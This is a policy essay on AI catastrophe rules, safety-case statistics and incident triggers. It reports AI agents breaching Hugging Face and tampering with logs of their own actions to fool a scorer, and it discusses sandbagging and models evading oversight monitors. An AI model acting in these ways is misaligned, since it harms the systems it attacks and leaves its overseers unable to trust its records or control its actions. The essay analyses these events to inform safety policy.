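The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) that AI could destroy or permanently cripple civilization in two ways. One is a single disaster, which she calls the decisive route and whose usual example is a takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence. The other is the accumulative route, in which smaller disruptions interact over years and weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Her scenario for this route combines manipulation, insecure computer systems, mass surveillance, loss of trust, economic instability and violations of rights.

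This argument depends more on how harms interact than on how they add up. For example, false information could teach people to ignore official warnings, and a later attack on the power grid could then kill far more of them than it otherwise would. A regulator who looked at each disruption separately would miss this, and so would one who added up deaths and dollars, because lost trust has no obvious place in either total. The event that causes the collapse might also be fairly small, and a single-incident test could attribute all the harm to it or leave out what made it so destructive.

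Kasirzadeh's argument is strongest where damage builds up faster than people can repair it. Small accidents normally leave time for repairs, but harm to institutions may not, because it can be hard to notice and slow to reverse. However, she relies on scenarios and on how complex systems behave in general. This shows that an accumulative catastrophe is possible, but not how likely it is or how much total harm should count as a warning.

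Lawmakers also have good reasons to keep catastrophe rules narrow. SB 53's stated purpose is to alert the public to serious risks from the most advanced models without burdening smaller companies whose models are less advanced. If a law added up every loss, a model could count as catastrophic just because many people used it. With 500 million users, average losses of just over $2 each would exceed $1 billion. A company would then have to treat ordinary mistakes like a biological attack, and the few important warnings might get lost among the rest.

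This objection is weaker against a total that counts only certain kinds of harm. The original RAISE Act probably allowed harm from separate incidents to be added together, but the harm had to come from weapons of mass destruction or from serious crimes by a model acting without meaningful human intervention. Most ordinary mistakes would not have counted, however many people used the model. Lawmakers could therefore have kept the rule focused on dangerous conduct without requiring all the harm to come from a single incident.

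The other defence of narrow rules is that existing law deals with smaller harms. The amended RAISE Act's duties add to those under other laws, and under Anthropic's proposed framework, compliance would not protect a company from liability under state law. Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* argues that a narrow law can still impose demanding obligations on the companies it covers.

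Existing law works reasonably well for a company that loses $2 million, knows why, and can afford a lawyer, but much less well for a person who loses $20 and never learns that an AI system was responsible. When people sue separately, nobody is responsible for adding up the total harm either. The Institute for Law & AI proposes that California require reports of any death, serious injury or substantial property damage to which a model materially contributes through the kinds of conduct that SB 53 covers. This would let the state see repeated smaller harms without classifying each one as a catastrophe.

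### Using the single-incident test to stop a model

A narrow definition is harder to justify when it also determines whether a government can stop a model. In October 2026, Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill, the AEGIS Act. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, which draws on reporting by Politico, the bill would let the government block a release only if the model risks killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control over the AI. The risk would also have to be imminent, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*.

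An independent evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Department of Commerce. The department would take the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to halt the release. A company spokesperson said the bill represents the proposals in Anthropic's June framework. Because that framework recommends SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, the harm would have to come from a single incident.

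Anthropic's spokesperson defended the proposals as sensible and pointed out that they let the federal government block or deter dangerous releases. The June framework presents court enforcement as one possible safeguard against officials who might use their power too broadly. It also suggests that lawmakers could start with a lighter approach and revisit it as models become more capable. Concern about overreach is reasonable, since a vague test for stopping a model would be easy to abuse, and a judge can apply a $1 billion threshold more consistently than a general standard of serious harm.

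But under the draft, no other federal department, agency or officer could order a company to stop releasing a model, Tom's Hardware reports. This limits the argument that other law can handle smaller harms. Victims of the 1,000 thefts could still sue, but the Department of Commerce could ask a judge to halt the release of the model behind them only if an evaluator found an imminent risk of a single incident above the threshold. The $2 billion already lost would not be enough on its own, though the thefts might help to prove that risk, because agents that can rob 1,000 companies over a year may be able to rob them all in a weekend.

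## How does a safety case argue for each kind of limit?

To show that an AI system will do little harm in total, a company can often measure the harm in a trial and scale it up. It usually has no disasters to measure, so to rule out a single disaster it has to argue from what the system is able to do and what would prevent it from causing one.

Suppose that an online retailer plans to let an AI agent handle refunds. It expects a million requests in the first year and wants to support two claims:

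- **Total harm:** the expected total loss over the year is at most €500,000.
- **Severe event:** the probability of any event that costs €10 million or more during the year is at most 1 in 1,000.

In symbols, the claims are $\mathbb{E}[S] \le B$ and $P(M \ge s) \le p$, where $B$ is the budget, $s$ is the severity and $p$ is the permitted probability. Proving the claim about total harm gives only weak support to the claim about severe events. Since the worst event cannot exceed the total,

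$$P(M \ge s) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[S]}{s} \le \frac{B}{s},$$

which is 5% in this example, or 50 times the permitted probability. The claim about severe events, in turn, does not limit how many small losses the agent may cause.

### The parts of each argument

In the retailer's initial trial of 10,000 requests, the agent makes 100 wrong refunds that cost €30 each on average. At that rate, wrong refunds would cost €300,000 over a million requests. If the errors are independent, a count of 100 has a standard deviation of about 10, so the true error rate is probably within 20% of the measured one. (The margin for the total loss is 28% if the sizes of the losses have a standard deviation equal to their average.) With a margin of 20%, wrong refunds should cost no more than about €360,000 a year, which leaves €140,000 of the budget for losses too rare to show up in the trial.

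| Claim | Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Total harm | The agent will handle at most a million requests | A cap on requests |
| Total harm | Wrong refunds will cost at most €360,000 | The trial, with an audit of every refund |
| Total harm | Real requests will resemble those in the trial | A comparison of customers, products and model versions |
| Total harm | Rarer losses add at most €140,000 on average | Estimates of their probability and size |
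| Severe event | The retailer knows every likely route to a €10 million loss | A hazard analysis, and outsiders who look for missed routes |
| Severe event | The probabilities of all the routes add up to at most 1 in 1,000 | Tests of the agent's abilities, limits on its access, and failure rates of the barriers |
| Severe event | The limits and barriers stay in place all year | Regular tests and checks of their settings |

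The case for the limit on total harm must account for severe events. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing €10 million adds only €10,000 to the expected total, but the same chance of losing €200 million adds €200,000 and pushes the total over budget. The retailer therefore needs to estimate how bad a severe event could be, which the claim about the worst single event does not require.

The limit on the probability of a severe event has to apply to all the routes to such an event combined. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that US regulators once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers of a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three. With a fixed limit for each danger, a developer could divide the dangers more finely and raise the total risk without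 breaking any limit.

### Why the claim has to state a horizon

If each use of a system independently has a probability $q$ of causing a severe event, the probability of at least one in $n$ uses is

$$1 - (1-q)^n \approx 1 - e^{-qn}.$$

With a probability of one in a billion per use, the result depends heavily on the number of uses:

| Number of uses | Probability of at least one severe event |
|---|---|
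| 1 million | 0.1% |
| 100 million | 9.5% |
| 1 billion | 63% |
| 5 billion | 99.3% |

A rate of one severe event per billion requests just meets the retailer's limit for a year with a million requests. A popular chatbot with the same rate would more likely than not cause a severe event within its first billion uses.

The formula assumes that uses are independent, which is doubtful when every copy of a model has the same flaws. Suppose instead that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model has a flaw that causes a severe event once in a million uses, and that without the flaw it never causes one. The average rate is still one in a billion per use, so the expected number of severe events in a billion uses is still one. But the probability of any severe event is now only 0.1%, and a flawed model would cause about 1,000 of them if nobody stopped it. Whether uses share a flaw therefore affects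 the claim about severe events but not the expected total.

Other industries choose time horizons to suit the activity. Koessler and colleagues cite a US limit of 1 in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent an aircraft from landing safely. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might suit companies' yearly planning, but point out that a group could take several years to develop a biological weapon. A one-year limit would not count that harm, even if the model's help in the first year made it possible.

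### What a clean record can support

Suppose that a system completes $n$ independent trials without a severe event. The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with this record is the one that would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 a year, a developer needs about 30,000 system-years without an event. Running 30,000 copies for one year could provide this evidence, but it would apply only to that version of the model and the tasks people gave it that year. A single event in those 30,000 system-years would raise the 95% upper bound to about 1.6 in 10,000 a year.

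The retailer's trial is far too short. After 10,000 requests with no severe event, the bound is 3 in 10,000 per request, which allows up to 300 severe events in a year of a million requests. To support its limit of 1 in 1,000 for the year, the retailer would need three billion requests without a severe event, or 3,000 times as many as it expects in that year. In general, to support a limit of $p$ per deployment, a developer has to test for the equivalent of $3/p$ whole deployments without a severe event, regardless of how many uses each deployment contains.

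Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, who study software reliability, examined this problem in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They were concerned with systems such as flight controls, which may have to fail less than once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Suppose that an assessor initially treats every failure rate as equally likely and then observes $t$ hours without a failure. The probability that the system will run for another $u$ hours without one is

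$$\frac{t}{t+u}.$$

A perfect year therefore gives only a 50% chance of another perfect year. To reach 99.9%, the assessor would need to see 999 perfect years. An assessor who is confident after a much shorter test must have been almost as confident before it.

Littlewood and Strigini then considered other evidence, including the rate at which engineers find and fix bugs, good development practice, and several versions of a program written by separate teams. They concluded that all this evidence together helps, but not nearly enough to support claims of such low failure rates for complex software. A system might still fail less than once in a billion hours, but nobody could demonstrate it.

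### Limiting what a system can do

Limits on ability or access avoid much of this problem because they do not depend on how often a system behaves well. If an agent cannot make a payment above €5,000, it will not make one even if it handles a billion requests. Suppose the retailer's bank also blocks the agent's account once it has paid out €200,000 in a day, and an audit would expose any fraud within 31 days. A fraud through this account could then cost at most €6.2 million, even if the retailer counts the whole month as one event. The retailer has to show that the bank enforces the limit, that the audits work and that the agent cannot get money by another route, but it does not need three billion safe requests as evidence.

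AI companies often argue that their models lack dangerous knowledge or skills. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Its *Issue Brief* (2025) says that members' biosafety thresholds mostly concern whether a model gives people with little scientific training significant help with biological weapons, beyond what other resources offer. The brief recommends testing the steps that hold attackers back, such as obtaining materials and fixing failed experiments. If a model can't help with a step that an attacker can't manage alone, the number of people who use the model matters much less.

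The brief also acknowledges that companies have no agreed definition of "significant" help, and that no single test is likely to settle whether a model has crossed the threshold. A model may also fail a test of ability because the testers prompted it badly, or because it did poorly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A failed test proves little if the model was not trying to pass, unlike a bank's payment limit, which works even if the agent tries to break it.

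### When barriers fail together

If a developer cannot make a severe event impossible, it can put several barriers in the way. Suppose the retailer has a fraud filter and a human reviewer, and each misses 1 in 100 large frauds. If their misses are independent, both miss only 1 in 10,000. This argument is attractive because it needs fewer tests. The retailer can support each barrier's rate with about 300 test frauds, all of which the barrier catches, but would need about 30,000 to support the combined rate directly.

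The multiplication fails if one cause can defeat both barriers. Let $c$ be the probability of such a shared failure, and let $a$ and $b$ be the rates at which the barriers otherwise miss. The probability that a fraud gets past both is

$$c + (1-c)\,ab.$$

If $c$ is 1 in 1,000 and the other two rates are 1 in 100, the result is about 1 in 900, or 11 times the rate for independent barriers. A third barrier that misses 1 in 100 lowers the result only to about 1 in 1,000 if the same cause can disable all three.

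Barriers can also fail together without a common fault, because some attacks are harder to catch than others. Suppose that 90% of frauds are crude and each barrier misses 0.1% of them, while 10% are skilled and each barrier misses 10% of those. Each barrier then misses about 1.1% of frauds overall. About 1 in 1,000 frauds gets past both barriers, and nearly all of those are skilled. Multiplying the two overall miss rates would give only about 1 in 8,400. The retailer needs to test both barriers on the same difficult cases, because an average miss rate on easy cases is a poor guide to how often skilled frauds will get past both.

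Anthropic had a shared failure of this kind. The company uses automated filters, called classifiers, to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on contractors' conversations with the company's models from May 2025 to April 2026. The Russian-language article *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026) reports that a setting intended only for Anthropic's own staff had switched off both the filters and the logging that could have revealed they were off.

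Anthropic later used a model to search the conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 as suspicious, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. The company found no clear malicious use. If the search missed nothing, the 95% upper bound on the rate of malicious use across the 133 million conversations would be about 1 in 44 million. But the contractors were vetted, so their record is poor evidence of how the public would behave. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had not considered these platforms as a possible source of risk, and the company acknowledged that the discovery made other unknown problems more likely. The failure is therefore evidence against two claims in a severe-event case, that the barriers are independent and that the list of routes is complete.

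### Following the path to harm

A causal risk model breaks a severe event into the steps that lead to it. For a biological attack, Koessler and colleagues suggest that separate assessors estimate how much an AI model would help with coming up with the idea, acquiring materials, producing a larger quantity, formulation and release. People may be able to test how much the AI model helps with one step even without a record of complete attacks.

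Small errors in the estimates for each step multiply over a long chain. An estimated 10% chance of success at each of five steps gives attackers an overall chance of 1 in 100,000. If the true chance at each step is 20%, the overall chance is 32 times higher. Each estimate must also be conditional on success at the earlier steps. Attackers who have already produced a pathogen are probably more skilled than average, so their chance at the next step is higher than a typical beginner's.

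Forecasters can instead estimate the probability of the severe outcome directly under different assumptions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the median expert put the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, but fell back to 0.4% if those models also had safeguards and screening of synthetic DNA orders was mandatory. Over ten years, 1.5% a year gives a 14% chance of such an epidemic, and 0.4% a year gives about 4%.

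These estimates give a severity, a probability and a time horizon, as a claim about severe events should. But they are opinions about something that almost never happens, and a median hides how much the experts disagree. They are more useful for comparing safeguards than for showing that a risk is below an exact number.

### The case for numerical risk thresholds

A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm, for example by requiring that a model add no more than a stated number of percentage points to the chance of a disaster. Koessler and colleagues suggest setting this threshold first, then using a risk model to find the capabilities that would exceed it, which become the capability thresholds in company frameworks. In the epidemic forecast, the virology skill adds 1.2 percentage points a year without safeguards and 0.1 with them. If a regulator allowed an increase of 0.5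 points a year, the skill would exceed the limit only without safeguards, so it would become a capability threshold that requires them.

Their main argument for risk thresholds is that they apply to the harm itself, while capabilities are only a proxy for it. A common unit also lets a company compare cyberattacks with biological weapons and focus its effort where it reduces risk most. If the company sets the threshold in advance, it can't decide after seeing the estimate that the risk is acceptable. The company can also look for cheaper or better safeguards, as long as they keep the risk below the threshold.

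The main objection is that nobody can estimate these risks reliably. There is little history of AI incidents to draw on, researchers do not fully understand how models fail, and companies and governments each hold information the other lacks. A strict numerical limit also gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate. Even with good estimates, people would disagree about where to set the limit. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

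They therefore recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them, at least until estimates improve. A company that exceeds one might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run further tests, but it would still decide what to do mainly by using capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum likewise considers risk thresholds a more direct measure but hard to apply reliably.

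This seems right for severe events, but the objection is much weaker for frequent small harms. The retailer can estimate the cost of wrong refunds to within 20% from one trial, and a regulator could check the figure. Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds may be especially justified where single events cause large-scale harm and no other company further down the line could be held responsible. The numbers are least reliable for those same events, so in many cases a strict limit on total harm is practical now but a strict limit on severe events is not.

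### How a current argument about severe harm holds up

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the models Anthropic had on July 15 were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic rates the risk as low, up from very low in February, but does not define "low" as a probability over a stated period.

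The argument has mostly the same parts as the retailer's case for severe events. Anthropic argues that expected harm from known misalignment is low, that it is unlikely to have missed severe misalignment, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most cases. It also argues that it has considered enough of the possible routes to harm. Much of this depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to be able to evade the company's oversight, because if they could, an absence of observed misbehaviour would prove little.

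Anthropic treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. For most reversible threats, it expects a misaligned model to make several harmful attempts and expects its own monitoring to catch at least one in time. Suppose a monitor has a 10% chance of catching each attempt. Over 30 independent attempts, it has a 96% chance of catching at least one. If a single attempt is enough to cause permanent harm, the chance of catching it is still 10%. Weak monitoring can therefore limit harm that builds up slowly, but a worst-event limit requires the monitor to catch the first attempt. The 96% figure also depends on the attempts being independent, so it doesn't hold if all 30 exploit the same blind spot.

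Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less weight to the safeguards and to the training meant to make the models behave well. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

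The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues kept all their conclusions. Their judgement supports the claim that the risk was low in July 2026 much more than it supports Anthropic's reasons. A safety argument that relies mainly on limited capability gets weaker as models become more capable, even if the safeguards remain as good as before.

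METR's earlier reviews also relied on limited capability. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low, citing the models' limited capabilities and experience with earlier models.

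METR was less satisfied with the February 2026 argument about a different danger, that AI might automate research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the argument, which rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, did not adequately support a rating of very low risk. By November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

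A safety case based on limited capability therefore needs a short horizon and a new argument for each stronger model. Even a short horizon may not be enough. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to bound the risk confidently even for the next few months.

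## Can counting incidents give warning before a severe one?

A company that cannot show in advance that a severe event is unlikely can still decide in advance what would make it stop. A trigger is a condition of this kind, which sets off a response such as a pause or a review. The retailer with the refund agent, for example, could pause the agent:

- after five unauthorized payments of any size (a count);
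- after a single loss of €10 million (one severe event);
- the first time the agent tries to get round its payment limit, even if the bank blocks it (a precursor, meaning a lesser event or near miss that shares causes with a severe one);
- before switching to a new model that the retailer expects to be able to get round the limit (a forecast).

A trigger set off by a severe event can only help to prevent the next one. A forecast can come before any incident, but it depends on someone's judgement. Counting precursors looks like a good compromise because they are real events that have done little harm, but it works only if enough of them happen before the severe event.

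### The chance that the severe event comes first

Suppose that precursors and severe events occur independently at constant average rates, with $r$ precursors for each severe event. Whatever has happened so far, the next event of either kind is a precursor with probability $r/(1+r)$. A trigger set at $k$ precursors goes off in time only if the first $k$ events are all precursors, so

$$P(\text{severe event before the } k\text{-th precursor}) = 1 - \left(\frac{r}{1+r}\right)^k.$$

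| Precursors per severe event | Acting on the 1st | Acting on the 5th | Acting on the 20th |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 38% | 85% |
| 100 | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% |

When the trigger count $k$ is much smaller than $r$, the average number of precursors per severe event, the chance that a severe event happens before the trigger goes off is close to $k/r$. For a trigger set at five precursors to have a 99% chance of going off first, there must be about 500 precursors per severe event.

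Nobody knows the ratio $r$ for a kind of event that has never happened. If $n$ precursors have occurred without a severe event, the reasoning behind the $3/n$ bound for a clean record implies, with 95% confidence, that $r$ is at least about $n/3$. A developer would therefore need about 300 precursors and no severe event to support a ratio of 100. A trigger that goes off after every five precursors would have gone off 60 times by then.

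Under the assumption of constant, independent rates, a fifth precursor does not make a severe event any more likely next week than it was before, so the trigger helps only because the response lowers the risk. A count is evidence of a higher risk only if the rates are uncertain or changing. In that case, five precursors in a month suggest a more dangerous system than five in five years, so a count trigger needs a time horizon.

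### Missed reports, slow responses and unrelated causes

Under-reporting lowers the effective value of $r$. If 100 precursors occur for each severe event but staff report only one in ten, the ratio of reports to severe events is 10. The chance that a severe event comes before the fifth report is then 38% instead of 5%.

A slow response has a similar effect. If an average of $m$ further precursors would occur before the response takes effect, the chance that a severe event comes first is

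$$1 - \left(\frac{r}{1+r}\right)^k e^{-m/r}.$$

With ten precursors a year and a ratio of 100, a six-month delay makes $m$ equal to 5 and raises the chance from 5% to 9.5%, about as much as waiting for five more precursors would.

The formula covers only the order of events, not whether the response helps. Suppose a severe event happens once every ten years on average, and half of these events have causes that the counted incidents do not share. If engineers completely fix the cause of the counted incidents, the chance of a severe event in the next ten years falls only from 63% to 39%. Pausing the whole system would prevent severe events with either kind of cause, but only while the pause lasts.

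In 2005, an explosion killed 15 workers at the oil company BP's Texas City refinery. Personal injury rates at BP's US refineries had been improving, and a panel that later reviewed the refineries found that BP had mistaken this for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions. Slips and falls have different causes from explosions, so counting them gave little warning of one. Similarly, the retailer could count €30 refund errors for years and learn little about organized fraud.

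### How many incidents are too many?

A low threshold gives earlier warning but more false alarms. Makers of self-driving vehicles face this choice under UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products that calls for tracking safety performance indicators. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an indicator as a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim in a safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the developer has to revise the argument.

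An indicator can be a count of collisions or an early sign, such as how often one sensor fails to detect pedestrians. UL says the standard it publishes does not set acceptable levels of risk, so developers have to choose the thresholds themselves.

Crossing a threshold does not always require stopping a vehicle. Koopman and Kane give the example of a budget that allows one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres. A single incident could be the one allowed or part of a trend, and only data from the whole fleet can show which. The table shows how often different count triggers would go off in a fleet that has driven 100 million kilometres, if incidents are independent.

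| Trigger | Fleet exactly on budget | Fleet with three times the budgeted rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more incidents | 63% | 95% |
| 2 or more | 26% | 80% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 58% |
| 4 or more | 2% | 35% |

Every trigger in the table either raises too many false alarms for the safe fleet or is too likely to miss the dangerous one. After a billion kilometres, a trigger set at 17 incidents would avoid both problems, with a 3% chance of a false alarm and a better than 99% chance of catching the dangerous fleet. But by then the dangerous fleet would have caused about 20 more incidents than its budget allows. That may be acceptable for dented bumpers, but severe events are too harmful to let them accumulate before acting.

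Medical researchers have long faced the same trade-off. In a common design for first trials of cancer drugs, doctors give a dose to three patients. If none has a severe side effect, they move to a higher dose, and if two or more have one, they stop. If exactly one does, they treat three more patients at the same dose and move to a higher dose only if none of the new patients has a severe side effect. With this rule, doctors stop 9% of the time at a dose that causes severe side effects in 10% of patients, and 83% of the time at a dose that causes them in half.

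Larger clinical trials usually have an independent board that examines the results at set points and can recommend stopping. Each examination is another chance for a false alarm. A board that looks five times and applies the usual 5% test each time has about a 14% chance of seeing an effect that isn't there. Statisticians therefore set stricter thresholds for each look. The O'Brien–Fleming rule requires very strong evidence at the first look and close to the usual standard at the last. An AI company that checks its incident count every week has a worse version of the same problem, since it may look hundreds of times.

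Drug trials also show how much a count depends on good records. Researchers know how many patients took the drug, follow each of them, and often have a comparison group. A regulator who hears about five AI incidents usually doesn't know how many uses they came from or how many others went unreported.

Even good records do not help if exposure grows faster than people can react. In a London trial in 2006, doctors gave six volunteers an experimental antibody a few minutes apart. All six became critically ill, because the last had received the drug before the first showed symptoms. European guidance now recommends a delay after the first person in such trials. A comparable precaution for AI would be to release a model to a few users and wait before expanding access, since there is no time to accumulate a count of incidents if the model reaches millions of people in a day.

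### When one injury stops a whole fleet

One severe event can justify stopping a system if it reveals a fault that every copy shares. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation with immediate effect.

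A single injury revealed a lot about how Cruise's cars behaved after a collision, though it was little evidence of how often they hurt people. The software had misread the impact and carried out a manoeuvre that any of the other cars might have repeated. Cruise soon recalled 950 vehicles to correct the software. The suspension fits Slovic and colleagues' argument that an accident matters for what people can learn from it as well as for its death toll.

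However, no rule set in advance required the department to end a permit after an injury of this kind, and the accident was not its only reason for acting. It also accused Cruise of misrepresenting the safety of its technology. Officials said the company had not initially shown them the footage of the dragging, which Cruise disputed. The department had already responded to a less serious event in August, when it asked Cruise to halve its fleet after a collision with a fire engine. That response did not prevent the October accident, which had a different cause from the August collision.

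After the suspension, Cruise never resumed its driverless taxi service, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024. A company that expects a similar suspension has a strong reason to report as little as possible, so a severe single-event trigger needs information from a source the company does not control.

### Escalating AI incidents before anyone confirms harm

A framework from April 2026 combines several kinds of trigger to decide when an AI incident needs an international response. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, apply eight criteria in sequence:

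1. AI helped to cause the incident.
2. No existing exclusion applies, such as one for military use.
3. The incident calls for immediate escalation, because a model has helped with a weapon of mass destruction, someone has taken a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or the developer has lost control.
4. The incident shares a root cause with earlier ones within a set time, in which case assessors judge them together.
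5. Harm has occurred and is severe, at level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale.
6. Containing the incident requires several countries to cooperate.
7. Permanent damage in one country affects others.
8. A near miss has revealed a weakness that other systems or countries share.

The assessors then escalate the incident, issue an alert or discard it. The third criterion is a precursor trigger, modelled on the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox. The fourth allows small incidents to be counted together, which the "single incident" wording of California's law does not. Gomez and colleagues borrowed this criterion from European financial rules that require firms to combine computer failures with the same root cause.

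Immediate triggers matter because a developer can often see the precursor but not the harm. If a thief copies a model's weights, the developer may discover the theft within hours but never learn what the thief does with them. Under California's SB 53, the developer must report such a theft only if it results in death, injury or property damage.

Gomez and colleagues applied the framework to ten incidents. It would have led to escalation in five, an alert in two and no action in three. It worked well for sudden, severe incidents in which AI had a clear role, such as a state-sponsored spying campaign that used Anthropic's coding tool, but the other results showed several weaknesses.

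An alleged plot to use the poison ricin led to no response, apparently because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. Asking first whether AI caused an incident makes sense for a framework about AI, but it can block the immediate trigger when there is little time to investigate. The assessors also discarded a case in which OpenAI allegedly failed to alert the authorities to violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. AI had not caused the attack, but the conversations could have given warning of it.

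The severity scale also handled accumulated harm badly. The Grok chatbot produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualized images an hour at its peak, and around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Gomez and colleagues judged many small harms together, which let them list both cases as escalations. Yet they report that neither case reached level 4 in any single category of harm when they applied the scale's numerical descriptions. Both scored 3 in several categories, but the scale has no way to combine those scores, so the escalations must have depended partly on judgement.

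Ongoing harms cause another difficulty, because a trigger that goes off whenever harm exists would never switch off. The paper proposes watching for an abnormal change instead, as banks do when fraud losses rise above a set tolerance. This is sensible, but it needs a baseline, and AI companies alone hold most of the data. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado's summary of the project, adds that some influence campaigns left no sign in any developer's systems, and that intelligence agencies and journalists found them.

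Ten incidents are also too few to test a trigger properly. Gomez and colleagues chose them to cover the main kinds of danger, so the exercise doesn't show how many false alarms the framework would raise in a year of ordinary incidents.

### The breach of Hugging Face as a precursor

The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is a good test of these triggers, because it did limited damage but suggested that worse was possible. OpenAI had been testing the agents on cybersecurity problems. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) dates the core of the attack to July 8, with a peak between July 11 and 13. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help. Hugging Face made it public on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert only on July 19, and the company traced the attack to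 its agents the next day.

The breach was far below the level of a severe-event trigger. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examine the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which define a reportable "critical safety incident" identically. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, and Arnold and Llerena concluded that none of those three applied to the breach.

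The remaining category is a kind of precursor trigger. It covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubted in July that the breach met every part of this definition. In August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told state lawmakers that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

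Both judgements came before August 26, when METR and another research group, Redwood Research, reported detailed findings that the agents had made a large effort to tamper with records of their own actions, mainly to fool the test's automated scorer. Their findings make it much easier to argue that the agents were deceptive, but whether the risk of catastrophe increased is still open to dispute. A trigger that depends on such findings is poorly suited to early warning because investigators may need weeks to establish them. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that a report should produce this information rather than require it beforehand.

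Under Gomez and colleagues' framework, the loss of developer control would probably have led to immediate escalation. But escalation can't begin until someone notices the event, and OpenAI took 12 days from the start of the main attack to notice it. The company conceded that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Mission Local reports that OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May.

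A count trigger might have gone off before July if outsiders had known what to count. OpenAI agents flooded the RubyGems registry in May, and a German website was hijacked the same month in an incident that Reuters later connected to the company. These could have been enough to set off a trigger with a threshold of two, though they might have counted as one incident if investigators had traced them to the same underlying failure.

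The number of known breaches rose quickly after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and Meta disclosed incidents too. Companies had started looking for breaches, so the rise doesn't mean that breaches had become more common. With a simple count trigger, better detection would look like greater danger, and the companies that searched hardest would be penalized. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymize their reports, which would reduce this penalty but make it harder to tell which company has a problem.

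The estimated size of the incident also grew after its discovery. Headlines collected by the AI Incident Database report that the agents had compromised a customer of a second company, Modal Labs, and several other accounts and services. Anyone applying a severity threshold in the first week would have underestimated the incident's size.

OpenAI responded, although no law required it to pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company stopped using advanced models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or reach the internet. The company later paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold.

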